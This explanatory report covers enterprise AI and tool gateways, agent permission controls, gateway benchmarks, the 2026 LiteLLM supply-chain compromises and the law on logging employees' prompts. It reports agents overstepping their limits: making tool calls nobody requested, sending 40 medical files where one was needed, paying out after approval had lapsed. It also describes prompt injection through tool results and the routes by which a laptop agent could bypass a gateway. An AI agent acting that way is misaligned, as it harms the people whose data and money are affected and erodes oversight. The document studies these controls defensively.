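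Most agents would struggle with 2,000 tool descriptions. At PayPal, the descriptions took up 140,200 tokens, about 70% of the text a model could consider at once. The Hub can instead give an agent two tools, one to search the catalogue and one to run the tools it finds, which together take about 1,300 tokens. In a test with 45 queries, a suitable tool was among the first five results about 96% of the time.

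Leaving a tool out of the search results doesn't stop an agent from calling it, so a separate check has to block forbidden calls. By default, the search covers every active server, including those the employee hasn't added, and if the search index is unavailable, the Hub goes back to listing all the tools on that connection.

That check can use the employee's own permissions. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a production gateway at a company they don't name, though two of them work at PayPal. An agent acting for a person there inherits that person's role and can never exceed it. The gateway controls which tools the person may use, and the system behind each tool controls which data the person may see. If the claims system hides a colleague's own claim from the analyst, her agent could therefore use the claims search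 but not open that claim.

The gateway also keeps the tokens that give access to those systems. The employee's program receives only a reference to a session, so it has no token to use elsewhere. Some tools run under a service account, a shared identity for software that often has wide powers. Before using such an account, the gateway checks that the employee is entitled to it, since otherwise anyone who could reach the tool would gain all the account's powers. The log records both the person and the account. Kumar and colleagues say that a security review could find out with one query what every agent had done for every user in the past month. The hard part for them was organisational, because every team with an MCP server had to route it through the gateway.

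### Why an employee's permissions can be too broad

The analyst can close tickets, delete attachments and change bank details. An agent checking one payment inherits all these permissions, though it needs none of them. An agent can also do more than its user asked, even without an attacker.

*OverAct* (2026) measures this tendency. Giving agents a list of permitted tools for each task cut unrequested calls substantially, and the agents still completed about as many tasks. Each unnecessary tool on the list added roughly the same number of excess calls, so a list that is only slightly too long still helps. But somebody has to know in advance which tools a task needs, and *OverAct* notes that such lists are rarely available in practice. The insurer could write one for a routine payment query, but could hardly do so for an open-ended request such as "sort out this complaint".

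Adding instructions to the prompt is an easier alternative. One added sentence reduced the study's measure of overreach by 24%, which is useful but leaves most of the problem. Asking models to justify each planned call made overreach slightly worse, because they treated a stated reason as permission to act. Justifications helped only when the system used them to filter out calls that the user's words didn't support.

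A gateway can also check the arguments of a permitted call. *ToolFence* (2026) proposes having a separate model write the rules from the user's request and the tool definitions before the agent reads any outside text. For a tool that sends money, a rule can require the recipient to come from a particular field of a particular lookup. The insurer could use such a rule to ensure that a payout goes to the account number in the policy record, even if an email the agent has just read gives a different one.

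For the riskiest calls, the gateway can wait for a person to approve them. This works only if few calls need approval. If 1% of the Hub's 55,314 daily calls did and each took a minute, somebody would spend more than nine hours a day on approvals, probably with less and less attention. Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose a manager approves a payout at ten o'clock, the fraud team freezes the claim at half past, and the agent pays at eleven. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests agents on this problem and records separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it still had authority when the action took effect. A tool gateway should therefore check the claim's status again just before letting the payment through.

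### ToolGateway and the claim that nobody can bypass it

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, combine many of these checks in a component called ToolGateway. It is part of a platform that companies with many branches use for work such as scheduling and staff training. Each tool call goes through six stages:

1. The gateway checks that the arguments have the right format.
2. It checks the permissions of the user who started the task.
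3. It checks that the call stays within the right company, brand and location.
4. It scores the risk and, if this is medium or high, stops until a person confirms.
5. It checks whether it has already carried out the same call for this task.
6. It carries out the call and logs the result.

The fifth stage matters because agents often retry after an error, and a retry could pay a claimant twice.

Pan and Hou tested the whole system on 537 real tasks from four weeks of operation. For tasks that change data, the system adds the Critic, a separate model call that reviews the agent's plan before ToolGateway acts on it.

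| System | Tasks completed | Unreviewed high-risk operations |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no controls | 62.4% | 12.8% |
| Full system without the Critic | 79.3% | 6.3% |
| Full system | 88.9% | 0.5% |

The 12.8% is more likely a share of all tasks than of high-risk operations. Pan and Hou interpret it as one in eight high-risk operations going ahead without review, but an agent with no controls has no reviewer, so all of its high-risk operations would have gone unreviewed. The figure also counts missing reviews rather than damage, so adding a reviewer would almost certainly reduce it.

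ToolGateway seems to account for only part of the measured safety. In the middle row, where ToolGateway runs without the Critic, the rate is more than twelve times as high as in the full system. Much of the safety therefore depends on the Critic, a language model that can misjudge a plan, rather than on fixed rules.

Pan and Hou claim that bypassing ToolGateway is "architecturally impossible". That is true only if the agent has no other route to the system it changes and no credentials of its own that the system would accept. Pan and Hou may well meet both conditions, since they control the platform their agents work on. But people can change the same records through the platform's ordinary interface, so the agents must be unable to use that interface. The claim describes the design, and Pan and Hou report no attempt to test it by bypassing ToolGateway. They list formal verification of ToolGateway's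 properties as future work.

An agent running on an analyst's laptop can usually reach tools without going through the gateway. If it runs with her permissions, it may be able to use her browser, saved logins and command line. If the company's ticket system accepts her login from any program, the agent can connect to it directly.

The insurer could come much closer to making the claim true by running the agent in a separate environment that has none of her logins and can connect only to the two gateways. It could also set the ticket system to accept an agent's changes only from the MCP gateway. These restrictions suit an agent that handles payment queries better than a developer's agent, which has to run commands and download software.

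Pan and Hou also describe three "enterprise disasters", including one in which an agent changes another brand's records. These are types of failure, not documented incidents, so they don't show how often agents cause such harm at work.

### When every call is allowed but the sequence is harmful

Suppose the insurer lets the analyst's agent read medical files and send email to an outside firm that assesses claims. The agent reads 40 files and sends them all to the firm in one email, though the firm needed only one file. A gateway that checks each call separately would allow all 40 reads and the email, because the analyst is allowed to read every file, the firm is an approved recipient and email is an approved tool.

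An agent may do this because it misunderstood the request or because it followed an instruction hidden in something it read, an attack known as prompt injection. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the public internet, explains that agents treat tool descriptions and resource contents as trusted before choosing a call's arguments. PayPal's Hub returns each tool's result unmodified, so an instruction hidden in a result would reach the agent.

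*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of controls for agents, identifies the same limit. Checking permission for each call can't detect sensitive content passed as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. A DLP filter on the email might catch it, though such filters make errors.

Small amounts can add up in the same way. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $500 without approval, it can issue 40 refunds of $450, or $18,000 in total, without breaking the rule. The gateway needs to keep a running total, much as PayPal's model gateway does for each person's spending.

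Enforcing a rule about sequences of calls requires a record of earlier calls. *ToolFence* keeps such a record and limits how many times an agent may make a given call. It also labels each tool by its effect, such as reading, communicating, moving money or deleting. With 2,000 tools there are about 4 million ordered pairs, too many to review, but six labels give only 36. The insurer could then write a single rule requiring an agent that has read a medical file to get approval before communicating with anyone outside the company.

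That rule would also interrupt the analyst when she has a good reason to send a medical report, and there is little evidence on how often this would happen. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that strict permissions can block calls whose arguments vary for legitimate reasons. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) compares rules enforced at the tool with rules written in the prompt, but warns that it tested too few harmless exchanges to establish a general rate of wrongful refusals.

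The earlier calls must also have gone through the gateway. If the agent read copies of the medical files stored on the laptop, the MCP gateway would have no record of this and would let the email through.

Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, similarly conclude that an individual MCP server can't follow a chain of actions across other servers. They sort ten common MCP risks by where a company can best deal with them. Five, including weak authentication and excessive permissions, are best handled at the server. Two, missing audit records and unapproved servers, are best handled at the gateway. The other three, including hidden instructions, would require changes to MCP itself, because it delivers data and instructions to the model through the same channel.

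The sorting is based on their judgement and one case study of a file-transfer server. The server's developers tried to mark outside content so that the model would treat it as data, but this failed because MCP has no way to carry such marks. A gateway can't stop the model from obeying a hidden instruction, but it can limit the damage by blocking the tool call that follows.

### How gateways perform in tests

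The way a gateway presents tools can affect how easily attackers mislead an agent. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 524 tasks, 300 of them attacks, through seven MCP gateways and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Four of the gateways, including LiteLLM (the program behind Okta's model gateway), show the agent every tool at once. The other three, including Maxim AI's Bifrost, have the agent look for tools as it needs them, which PayPal's Hub can also do.

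Agents using GPT-5.1 completed more tasks when they could see every tool than when they had to search for tools. That advantage disappeared with the stronger GPT-5.4, and agents that searched did better once there were many irrelevant tools. They also remained much less likely to fall for indirect attacks. Almost all of this difference came from attacks planted in the tools, which they probably resisted better because they read fewer malicious descriptions.

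PayPal introduced tool search mainly to save tokens and help people find tools, but these results suggest it may also improve security. Zheng and colleagues didn't test PayPal's Hub, and both models they tested are older than OpenAI's GPT-6 family, so the size of the effect may have changed.

An employer that uses several controls also needs them to apply the same policy. Shaw (2026) tested this in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Oathpost can check a tool call in the agent's own code, at an MCP gateway, at a network proxy or in a coding agent's hook. All four get their decisions from the same central service.

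Each control's decision matched the one made in the agent's code for every test case the control could carry, with one exception. For a few unusual argument values, the hook never queried the central service. If an administrator had set the system to fail closed, the hook blocked the call but didn't record the decision. If it was set to fail open, the hook didn't stop the call and only added one to a count of missing records. Oathpost fails open by default, even for users whose policy an administrator has set to "enforce". An employer should therefore test what its own product does when a check fails instead of relying on the name of the setting.

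Of 1,540 cases, 1,195 never reached the MCP gateway and 1,188 never reached the hook. Most of these gaps came from the way Shaw had set up the test. Excluding those gaps, each control still missed a little over a fifth of the cases. The network proxy missed 367, or 24%. A control that never receives a network address, for example, can't apply a rule about it.

Shaw also deliberately broke the controls to see whether the tests would detect the faults. In 217 cases, the fault dropped an argument from the request. In 97 of those, the decision stayed the same and only the audit record revealed the fault. An investigator relying on such a log would know that the insurer had allowed a call, but not exactly what it had allowed.

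The checks were fast enough for most office work. The median decision took 40 milliseconds in the agent's code and 92 at the MCP gateway, so 50 calls through the gateway would add less than five seconds. Shaw measured these times on one laptop, using synthetic requests and a policy written for the test.

### Bringing model calls and tool calls together

According to Sasidharan and colleagues, PayPal governs models and tools separately but is working to extend its model gateway's entry point to MCP tool calls and agents, with "identity, policy and audit applied to every action". In practice, this can only cover actions that go through the entry point. A command that an agent runs on a laptop still won't go through it unless the agent has to ask for permission first.

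Even so, a company that has both sets of records can compare them to find tool calls that may have bypassed its MCP gateway. Suppose in one week the insurer's model gateway records 10,000 tool calls proposed to agents on laptops, and its MCP gateway carries 3,500. The other 6,500 either never happened or took another route. Most are probably harmless, such as agents reading files in a project folder. But if 200 of them are commands that change tickets through a saved login, the insurer has found a route around its MCP gateway. It can then put the login out of the agents' reach or have the ticket system refuse it.

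## The risks of sending every prompt through one system

The more AI traffic an employer sends through its gateway, the more an attacker gains by breaking into it. The gateway can obtain the credentials for every model the company pays for, and it handles prompts and answers in readable form. If it also carries tool calls, whoever controls it may be able to query the company's databases. A fault in the gateway can also interrupt all employees' AI use at once, because they are supposed to have no other route to the models.

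Some employers protect their gateways badly. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of 3,074 internet-facing gateways that run LiteLLM, the open-source program behind Okta's gateway. About 295 (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login. Before LiteLLM released a fix, anyone who got in this way could run their own code on the server and perhaps reach the rest of the company's cloud systems. A separate flaw let callers with a meaningless token use the gateway's MCP tools, and Wiz saw attackers exploit it on decoy servers.

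The 9.6% doesn't apply to gateways in general. The scan would miss companies that keep their gateways on internal networks, and those companies are probably more careful in other ways too.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Even a well-configured gateway can receive a malicious update. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

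The attackers got the publishing credential through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. They had broken into the Trivy project weeks earlier. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, the scanner's developer replaced the stolen credentials, but not all at once, so the attackers may have obtained some of the new ones. On 19 March they added malicious code to Trivy.

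LiteLLM's build system didn't specify which version of the scanner Trivy to use, and it picked up a compromised one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the scanner ran in the same environment as the step that publishes releases, so it could read the long-lived credentials kept there. The attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI without having to change LiteLLM's source code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces these releases to an API token exposed through Trivy.

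The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, including keys for model providers, and sent them to the attackers. It also installed a backdoor. In the first version, the malware ran when the gateway started. In the second, published 13 minutes later, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, found the malware in LiteLLM by accident while testing a plugin for the Cursor code editor that downloaded LiteLLM as a component. A mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until his computer became unresponsive, which led him to investigate. Trend Micro judges that without this mistake the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

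Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the upload. The security firm lilMONSTER reports PyPI's own figure as 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI imposed the quarantine, so its figure deserves the most weight, and 40 minutes is probably too short. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, which is the safest window for an employer to use.

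The download counts are easier to reconcile, because they differ mainly in the length of time they cover. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* gives 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, or roughly 1,000 a minute, while lilMONSTER gives more than 119,000 over the longer period, or roughly 800 a minute. Neither is a count of victims, since an automated build system can download the same package many times a day.

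OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-written summary, claims that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads. It may include pipelines that used a cached copy, or that use LiteLLM but never ran the malicious versions. None of these figures shows how many organisations lost credentials.

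### The October compromise

On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, and this time LiteLLM's own release system built and signed it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key for an experimental agent platform in a public code repository. Staff noticed quickly and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

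Attackers used it 136 days later. On the platform they found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code, and used it to steal two engineers' tokens. They then triggered the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster.

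| Installation | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI package, no fixed version | Exposed if installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by LiteLLM's cautious estimate | Exposed if installed between about 11:40 and 13:23 UTC |
| LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the gateway) | Not exposed | Exposed if updated to the new version between about 11:40 and 14:20 UTC |
| Earlier version, not updated | Not exposed | Not exposed |

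In March, customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were also safe, but companies that built their own Docker image during the window could have included the malware in it. In October, customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were safe.

The March attack is weaker evidence against gateways than it first appears. Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically target AI systems. Even a company with no gateway was exposed if one of its developers installed a tool that contained LiteLLM, as McMahon did. A company running the official gateway image was not exposed.

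The October attack is stronger evidence. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware also took the provider keys stored in the gateway's database. Jensen and Wang report that in LiteLLM's other internal systems, the attackers looked mainly for keys to AI models.

### When to install an update

LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after March so that customers could check where they came from. That check would probably have passed in October, because a signature shows who released the software, not whether it is safe.

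Waiting a day before installing a new version would have avoided both attacks. Dholakia and Jaff plan a similar waiting period for the outside packages that LiteLLM uses. But waiting leaves known flaws open for longer. In March, LiteLLM told users they could stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier. Version 1.82.6 didn't contain the malware, but it had a flaw in how the gateway checks API keys, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.7. LiteLLM also warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. An employer could reasonably delay routine updates but review urgent security fixes the same day.

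### One gateway or fifty keys

Companies without a gateway also lose API keys, often one team at a time and without anyone noticing. Whether centralising the keys lowers the total risk depends on how likely an attacker is to get into the gateway compared with the teams' own systems.

Suppose the insurer has 50 teams, each with its own key, and each has a 4% chance a year of having it stolen. On average, two teams a year lose a key, and in 87% of years at least one does. If the insurer instead puts all 50 teams behind a gateway that attackers have a 2% chance a year of breaking into, the average number of teams affected falls to one a year. Over 50 years, the insurer could expect about 100 thefts without the gateway, or one break-in with it that affects all 50 teams at once.

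By this measure, the gateway is better as long as it is less likely to be broken into than the average team. A company with a competent security department should manage that, since teams without a gateway often keep their keys in a configuration file. But the gateways that Wiz found with a default master key may well be no safer than the average team. A gateway is also a more attractive target. Losing everything at once can do more harm than the same losses spread over decades, because a thief who reads every team's prompts may learn the company's strategy rather than just the details of one product.

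The gateway's best advantage is that it can limit the damage from stolen keys. If it brokers credentials as PayPal's does, it can use short-lived ones, which a thief could use only briefly. Sasidharan and colleagues keep the remaining secrets out of code and configuration files, and the gateway fetches them from a managed store when it needs them. If a provider reports that a credential is no longer valid, the gateway discards its cached copy.

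Short-lived credentials help much less while an attacker is still inside the gateway, because the attacker can keep requesting new ones. The October malware installed a backdoor and, on cloud servers, requested the machine's temporary credentials from the cloud provider. Central revocation also works only if someone revokes the credentials, and LiteLLM failed to do so for 136 days.

An employer can limit the damage by running separate gateways, for example one for claims and one for software development, each with its own credentials. This is less convenient than a single entry point. The employer can also store prompts on a different system, so that someone who breaks into the gateway can't read last year's conversations.

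### When a fault stops everyone

Ordinary faults have also caused trouble for companies that run LiteLLM. In September 2026, one customer's gateway repeatedly ran out of memory over three days and returned thousands of errors. This happened only when the model provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable. In July, another fault disabled a discount for repeated text in some coding sessions. Every answer was still correct, but the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. A team that connected directly to its provider would have avoided both faults.

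A gateway can also reduce downtime by switching to another provider when one fails. A team that depends on a single provider with 99.5% availability would lose about 3.6 hours a month. With a gateway that has 99.9% availability and can switch between two such providers, the team would lose about 44 minutes, nearly all from the gateway itself. This assumes that the providers fail independently and that either model can do the work. An employer that uses only one provider through a gateway has the gateway's downtime on top of the provider's.

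### Logging prompts is employee monitoring

A gateway that records what each person asks is also a system for monitoring employees. In the EU and the UK, the employer needs a lawful basis for this under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or its UK version. Employers commonly rely on their legitimate interests, such as preventing leaks. The monitoring must then be necessary for that purpose, and the employees' interests must not outweigh the employer's. Consent rarely works as a basis, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer.

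The employer also has to tell staff what it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the records once it no longer needs them. If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must assess the impact before monitoring starts. The UK regulator's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers tells employers to look for less intrusive ways to achieve the same aim, and to seek the views of workers or their representatives during the assessment unless there is a good reason not to.

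In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that an employer needs a stronger justification to read the content of employees' messages than to monitor their flow. A company had read an engineer's private messages on a work messaging account and dismissed him. The court found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had warned him that it might read the content of his messages. The case was decided under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also applies in the UK.

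Employers need a justification for keeping usage records even when the records leave out the content of prompts. In 2024 Italy's data protection regulator advised employers to keep metadata about staff emails, such as sender, recipient and time, for no more than 21 days in most cases. Longer storage generally requires a union agreement or official authorisation. The advice concerns email, but an AI gateway's usage records are similar. Under such a limit, the insurer could still enforce a monthly budget by keeping a running total for each person and deleting the records of individual requests.

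German employers with a works council need its agreement to introduce any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would normally include a gateway that logs use by name. UK workers have no comparable veto. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer couldn't see what those accounts recorded, so the court found that it wasn't monitoring staff in a way that required the council's agreement. This was an interim decision on particular facts, but it shows that a German employer may find it quicker to tolerate private accounts than to introduce a gateway that logs employees' use.

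Logging could plausibly drive employees away from approved tools, especially those who want help with a grievance letter or don't want their managers to know how much they rely on AI. This effect appears to be largely unmeasured. An employer could test for it by storing full prompts in some departments and only usage records in others, then comparing use of the approved tool and asking staff anonymously about private accounts. The employer would have to describe the logging accurately to both groups.

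### What an investigator can learn from each kind of log

Suppose a claimant's medical file appears online, and the insurer wants to know whether the analyst sent it to a model.

| Question | Usage records only | Full prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose credential made a request, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| Which model answered, and what did it cost? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the medical file go to the provider? | No, though the size and time of requests may narrow the search | Yes, if it went through the gateway |
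| Which claimants does the insurer have to notify? | No | Usually |
| Did the analyst or her agent choose to send the file? | Rarely | Sometimes, from the surrounding conversation |
| Did she also send it through her phone? | No | No |

Usage records are enough for billing, capacity planning and spotting when a stolen credential is suddenly used to make thousands of requests. They can also reveal a lot about a person. PayPal's gateway, for example, can email an employee's leaders a digest when her spending reaches a limit. The digest helps control costs, but a manager could easily start treating token counts as a measure of effort.

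Full logs make a leak much easier to investigate, as the New South Wales authority's long search for the right files suggests. But they create a second copy of every secret employees type. A claimant who asks the insurer for her personal data may be entitled to what the logs contain about her, and the insurer has to be able to find it.

Logs can also expose credentials. In March 2026, a week before the malicious releases, LiteLLM disclosed that some configurations of its filters could write callers' API keys in plain text to spending logs and monitoring systems. People with permission to view them could read the keys.

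An employer can compromise between the two kinds of log. PayPal's metrics service reads copies of requests and answers to calculate its measurements but doesn't store their content. An employer could also store a fingerprint of each uploaded file, calculated with a secret key. If the medical file leaked, an investigator could calculate its fingerprint and look for a match in the log, which wouldn't contain anyone's medical details. But changing a single character in the file would prevent an exact match.

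Another option is to keep full text for a short period and require two people, such as a security officer and an employee representative, to approve each search. The period has to be longer than the employer usually takes to discover a leak. If the insurer deletes prompts after 30 days but typically takes two months to notice a disclosure, it accepts the intrusion and the risk of theft but has already deleted the evidence when it looks for it. For most departments, the insurer would probably do better to keep usage records with fingerprints, and to store full text only for the few uses where it must later explain a decision.
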